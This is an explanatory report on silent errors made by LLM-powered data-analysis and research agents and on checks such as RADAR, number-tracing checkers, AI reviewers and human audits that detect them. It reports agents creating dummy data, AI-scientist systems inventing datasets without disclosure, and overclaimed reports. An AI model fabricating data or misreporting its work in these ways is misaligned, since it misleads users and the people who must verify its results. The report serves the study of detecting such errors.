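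In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) counted how often an agent made up data, along with its other errors. The agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched collision data for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. It attempted three steps 219 times each: preparing the data, separating likely Higgs events from background, and sorting events into categories. An attempt failed if its output didn't exactly match the reference.

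| Error | Preparing | Separating | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data weights were zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent created dummy data | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong function call | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Wrong name for a data field | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Code ran but misinterpreted the task | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total failures | 93 | 25 | 57 |

A weight determines how much an event counts, so events with zero weight are in the table but add nothing to the result. An array of zeros is valid input, but adding up the weights would reveal the problem. Dummy data accounted for 23 of the 175 failures, or 3.5% of all attempts. The study doesn't report how often the agent disclosed the dummy data, so some of the 23 cases may not be overclaims.

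Newer agents seem to invent data less often. Shen and colleagues found no made-up datasets and one typed-in result in 96 repositories, and hard-coded values were rare in *Into the Unknown*. But the tasks differ between studies, and Shen and colleagues excluded 79 repositories because datasets or model files were unavailable. A finished paper can also hide made-up data, as happened when the AI-scientist systems invented datasets without disclosing it.

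### One sentence, two tests

Suppose the parcel agent writes in its report, "The new sorting system cut average delivery time in the north from 4.2 to 2.8 days last year." Software can test whether the numbers match the log, but that doesn't test whether the evidence justifies the wording.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker does the first kind of test by comparing the words around a number with the labels in the agent's result files. Say that the files contain these entries:

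`north.last_year.mean_days = 2.8`
`north.depot_a.last_year.mean_days = 2.4`
`load_seconds = 2.8`

If $C$ is the set of content words in the sentence and $E$ the set of words in an entry's label, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The sentence has 11 content words, and the first label has five. They share four ("north", "last", "year" and "days") and contain 12 different words between them, so the score is $4/(\sqrt{12}\sqrt{11})$, or about 0.35. The loading time is also 2.8, but its label scores zero because it shares no words with the sentence.

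The checker then replaces 2.8 with ten nearby values, such as 2.6 and 3.0, to test whether a wrong number would score as well. One substitute, 2.4, matches the entry for Depot A and scores 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 for 2.8. Because 2.8 scores higher than every substitute and above the minimum of 0.12, the checker certifies it. The checker tests 4.2 the same way.

In the study, people confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. The checker certified only about a quarter of all results, though, and most of the rest were also traceable, so an uncertified number isn't necessarily wrong. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

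The checker would also certify 2.8 if the sentence said that the sorting system had "lengthened" delivery times. Neither "cut" nor "lengthened" appears in the label, so swapping them doesn't change the score. Another program could catch this error by comparing 2.8 with 4.2, but it couldn't show that the sorting system caused the drop.

The depot figures from the start of this report make that doubtful, because the average fell only as parcels moved to the faster Depot A.

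The word "cut" could be right if the new system sent more parcels to Depot A. But if a large new customer was near Depot A, the system may have had nothing to do with it. The log would be identical in both cases, so someone has to find out why the parcels moved. Until then, the agent could safely write that average delivery time fell from 4.2 to 2.8 days as more parcels went through Depot A, although both depots got slower.

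## Checks added to execution and what they leave to people

Many silent errors are harder to detect than a wrong number, which software can check against the log, but easier than an unsupported word such as "cut", which takes outside knowledge to judge. A program or a reviewer could find them if given information that ordinary execution feedback leaves out.

A run-time check is a rule that software applies during a run to compare an agent's operation with recorded facts about the data or task. One such rule can use LeakBench's record of when each column becomes available. MooseBench similarly compares finished simulation files with an expert's equations. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues built to reduce silent errors like those of DS-STAR, applies run-time checks to data analysis in general.

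### How RADAR checks a query

RADAR first describes every available file, including its columns and some typical values, and records whether it read all or only part of the file. A language model then picks the files that seem relevant to the question, and the agent receives extracts from them, each labelled with its place in the original file.

The agent then uses eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running an SQL query, running Python and submitting an answer. A query must name its input tables and its output. RADAR stores each request with facts about the result, such as the column names and the number of rows.

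Suppose the agent has to add up sales in the United States:

1. The agent loads the sales table, and RADAR records its columns and row count.
2. The agent inspects the `country` column, and RADAR records that the only values are "USA" and "Canada".
3. The agent submits a query with the filter `country = 'United States'`.
4. RADAR compares the filter with the recorded values, rejects the query before it runs, and sends back the two values that do occur.
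5. The agent changes the filter to "USA" and resubmits the query.

RADAR may reject the filter only if it has a complete list of the column's values. Let $L$ be the list from the inspection, $d$ the number of distinct values in the column (ignoring blanks), and $\tau$ the longest list that RADAR will compile. The list is complete if

$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\text{set}(L)| = d$$

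The list has no repeats and exactly as many entries as the column has distinct values. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, RADAR skips the check and runs the query.

RADAR also rejects a column name that appears in none of the input tables. If a query joins two multi-row tables without a matching condition, RADAR prompts the agent to add one or confirm that every combination is intended. This rule stopped the faulty merge of two top-five rankings before it produced 25 rows. When a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR inspects the values and keys involved and reports what it finds, but leaves the decision to the agent because an empty result can be correct.

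The complete-list rule applies only to SQL in the forms it supports, so it would not catch the same mistake in a pandas filter. It would also accept `country = 'Canada'` in an analysis of American sales, because Canada is in the list.

### What changed over 1,054 tasks

With the same DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) model, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors and RADAR made 289. Non-deliveries also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR didn't reduce silent errors by making the agent give up more often. Together, the two kinds of failure fell from 46.4% of tasks to 29.7%.

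The improvement was very uneven. The numbers of cases below are estimates from the published percentages:

| Primary error | DS-STAR, share of delivered results | RADAR, share of delivered results | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% | 120 to 38 |
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% | 171 to 161 |
| All other silent errors | 11.8% | 8.8% | 114 to 90 |

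Transformation errors, such as bad joins, account for about 70% of the drop. RADAR can often detect them from row counts and keys. Scope errors barely changed and now make up more than half of the remaining silent errors. Finding one requires knowing which rows the user meant, and the table doesn't contain that information.

Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with parts removed. Without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Removing the initial extracts from the files instead raised them to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's total. Showing the agent the relevant data therefore mattered at least as much as checking its operations. The researchers switched off all the checks together, so the contribution of the complete-list rule alone is unknown.

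Even with its extra checks, RADAR took 89 seconds per task on KramaBench, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and cost about a third as much. But much of the gain in correct answers came from DABStep, which has groups of near-identical questions. RADAR also scored lower than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy questions, at 80.6% compared with 86.1%.

### Wrong numbers that match everywhere

A check that compares two records can't find an error that both contain. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this using 74 small scientific calculations, each with a program, a log, a results file and a short report. Dong made a faulty copy of each calculation. In 49 copies the documents disagreed, for example because the report gave a different number from the log. In the other 25, all the documents contained the same wrong number.

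Software that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. Rerunning the programs exposed 70 of the 74 faults. In the other four, the true and altered values were so close to zero that the comparison treated them as equal. Rerunning worked well because the programs were correct, whereas a program with a wrong filter would have reproduced its wrong answer.

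Dong also had GPT-5.6 Terra review every item four times, and counted an item as flagged if any review found a serious problem. The model flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 objections rested on faulty arithmetic. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean versions, but eight of those objections correctly identified mistakes in the supposedly clean material.

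Rules and models also found different faults in data. Dong planted faults in 140 tables and left another 140 clean. A rule-based checker, written from the column descriptions, flagged 92 of the faulty tables and no clean ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together, the two flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

The model was better at detecting mixed units and swapped columns. One table gave the average radius of three atoms as 1.6 picometres, although their radii differed by up to 135 picometres. The largest radius must therefore be at least 135 picometres, so the average can't be below 45 picometres. The planted error was the conversion of that cell to ångströms.

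But the model found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, even though a line of code can detect such rows. Neither method found any of the 20 tables in which outcome values had been moved between rows, because each row still looked normal on its own.

### Reviewing the paper or the log

Luo and colleagues tested how much better a reviewer detects flaws when it sees the logs and code as well as the paper. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 cases, half of them with the flaw, from projects by the two AI-scientist systems they had studied, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A reviewer running on Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each case from the paper alone, then again with the logs and code.

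From the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. With logs and code, it was right 74% of the time:

| Flaw | Right, paper alone | Right, with logs and code | Flaws found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
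| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Leakage detection improved most, which makes sense because a paper can describe a proper split while the code trains on the test rows. The researchers had to plant some of the flaws, including leaks, by editing code and logs, and planted leaks may be easier to find than natural ones.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this balanced test. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, a reviewer with these overall rates would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound projects, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct.

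Newer models do much better on a simpler task. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step. To test whether a reviewer could use those records, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) took 50 claims from one of its reports and corrupted 25, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the corrupted claims. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

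They scored it with F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of corrupted claims found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number missed. The reviewer scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the low score means the reviewer missed most of the corrupted claims. The reviewer could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss, so some of those misses may have been sensible caution.

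The record also has to be easy to search. Only three of six reviewers of a Kosmos report noticed that someone had changed a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The dataset summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of giving it.

Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's records for this kind of search, so the comparison favours their system. The test measures only whether the report matches the record, so if the agent averaged the wrong column and reported the result accurately, the claim would count as correct.

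A reviewer needs facts about the data in addition to the code. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a climate analysis system that gives its reviewer models the minimum, mean and maximum of the results and the dimensions of the arrays. The stray 9s in the delivery survey, for example, would show up in the maximum but not in the code.

### Models that review their own work

The easiest check to add is to have the model review its own analysis, but DS-STAR's 405 silent errors all got past a built-in review by a model. Some agents skip self-review entirely. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on GLM-5.2 that wrote "To be filled in" where it should have described the weakest point of its own analysis.

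Dong compared self-review with review by another company's model on code for scientific calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the code, and each reviewer read every program eight times:

| Reviewer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reading its own code | about 26% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra found far more faults, but it also flagged over a third of the correct programs. The comparison doesn't prove that Haiku favoured its own work, because the two models may differ in ability. When the instructions presented the whole research problem instead of the step that the code was meant to solve, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because the code solved only that step.

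A second model's review can also be unreliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of general programming, ten models reviewed code written by other models. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Combining AI reviewers finds more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none found were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A missing analysis is harder to notice than two numbers that contradict each other, because nothing on the page draws attention to it.

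Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their objections. Models can also miss the same errors. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose shared errors reduced it to the equivalent of about two independent votes.

### How many errors people find

Human experts also miss most errors when time is short. Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in an agent-written paper, leaving out any that were very easy or nearly impossible to find, and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review the paper.

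Four reviewers who had the paper and code but no AI tools found one planted error between them. The other four could also question an auditing agent with access to the full record, and they found an average of 3.5 each. This is a large improvement, but 3.5 is still less than a tenth of the planted errors, and the groups were very small.

The first group reported 21 problems, of which one matched a planted error. The second reported 33, of which 14 matched. The unmatched problems from both groups could be false alarms or real faults in the original work, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

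Studies of related tasks suggest that these reviewers weren't unusually careless. The survey on agent swarms cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, did measure false alarms. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as rarely when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

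People also have trouble catching an AI's error when they have made the same one. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. They gave more weight to wrong AI estimates that matched their own first error.

A clearer display of the analysis may help people spot wrong claims. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, showed 90 people ten claims about visits to an online shop. Four of the claims were wrong. One described customers aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had left out the age filter. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw code, and some saw a panel listing the steps and results in plain form. Participants with the panel gave the wrong claims lower accuracy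 ratings than the other participants did. But the panel also marked the errors in red, so participants may have trusted the colour without checking the steps.

Code can reassure people who can't check it. In another experiment by Law and colleagues, participants rated the accuracy of claims, all of which were correct, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation and 2.44 with code, although 17 of the 30 people who saw code were beginners at programming or had never programmed.

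Miao, Pritchard and Zou's AI reviewer of selective analyses agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 analyses (70%). Both passed most analyses, so they would have agreed about as often if each had kept its pass rate but chosen which analyses to pass at random.

### What each check needs to know

The table lists the information that would expose each kind of error. An entry of "none" means the error itself doesn't produce an exception or warning.

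| Error | Exception or warning | Run-time check | Review of code and log | Judgement about the subject or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread column | Column names, if the agent uses one that doesn't exist | Permitted ranges, units and codes for missing values | The data dictionary beside the code | What the people who recorded the data meant |
| Wrong rows or faulty join | Memory and time limits, if the join is huge | Complete lists of values, and keys and row counts before and after a join | The question, the filters and the row counts | Which population and period the user wants |
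| Departure from a plan | None, unless the new code is invalid | The plan in a form software can read, with expected row counts and permitted variables | The written plan beside the code that ran | Whether the plan or the departure was better |
| Wrong test or ignored diagnostic | The numbers alone, in special cases such as a constant column | The diagnostic, its threshold and the analyses it rules out | How people collected the data, and every diagnostic in the log | Which quantity matters, and whether a near miss is acceptable |
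| Selective analysis | None | A record of every attempt in every session, or a commitment made before the outcomes are visible | The same record, with the reason for each new attempt | Which alternatives answer the question |
| Leakage | Column names, if new data lack the leaking column | Which rows are for testing, when each column becomes available, and the sources of derived variables | The path from the split to the score, and every use of test scores | When the user needs the prediction, and what people know by then |
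| Wrong unit, setting or equation | Numerical limits, if the values become extreme | Expected units, conserved quantities or a trusted equation | The request, the code and a separate calculation | Which physics applies, and whether the source is right |
| Overclaimed report | None | The source of each number and a list of files opened | The report beside the complete code and log | Whether the evidence supports the wording |

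Some of the knowledge in the last column is ordinary expertise. In one of the studies by Queen and colleagues, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it put every gene starting with "CD" in one family. Those letters mark molecules on the surface of cells, which needn't be related. The code ran and the record contained the rule, but a reviewer needed some biology to see that the rule was wrong.

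Experts also have to decide whether an objection matters. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents reanalysed published medical findings, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored how seriously each new result affected the original conclusion. A medical expert examined five high-scoring results from ordinary coding agents and found that four qualified the published finding only in limited ways.

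A better model might have avoided the mistake about gene names or scored the medical results more sensibly. But sometimes the agent doesn't know what the user wants. An economist using DiscoveryAgent wanted a description of how home insurance costs had changed in Florida. The agent kept trying to explain what had caused the changes, so the economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds.
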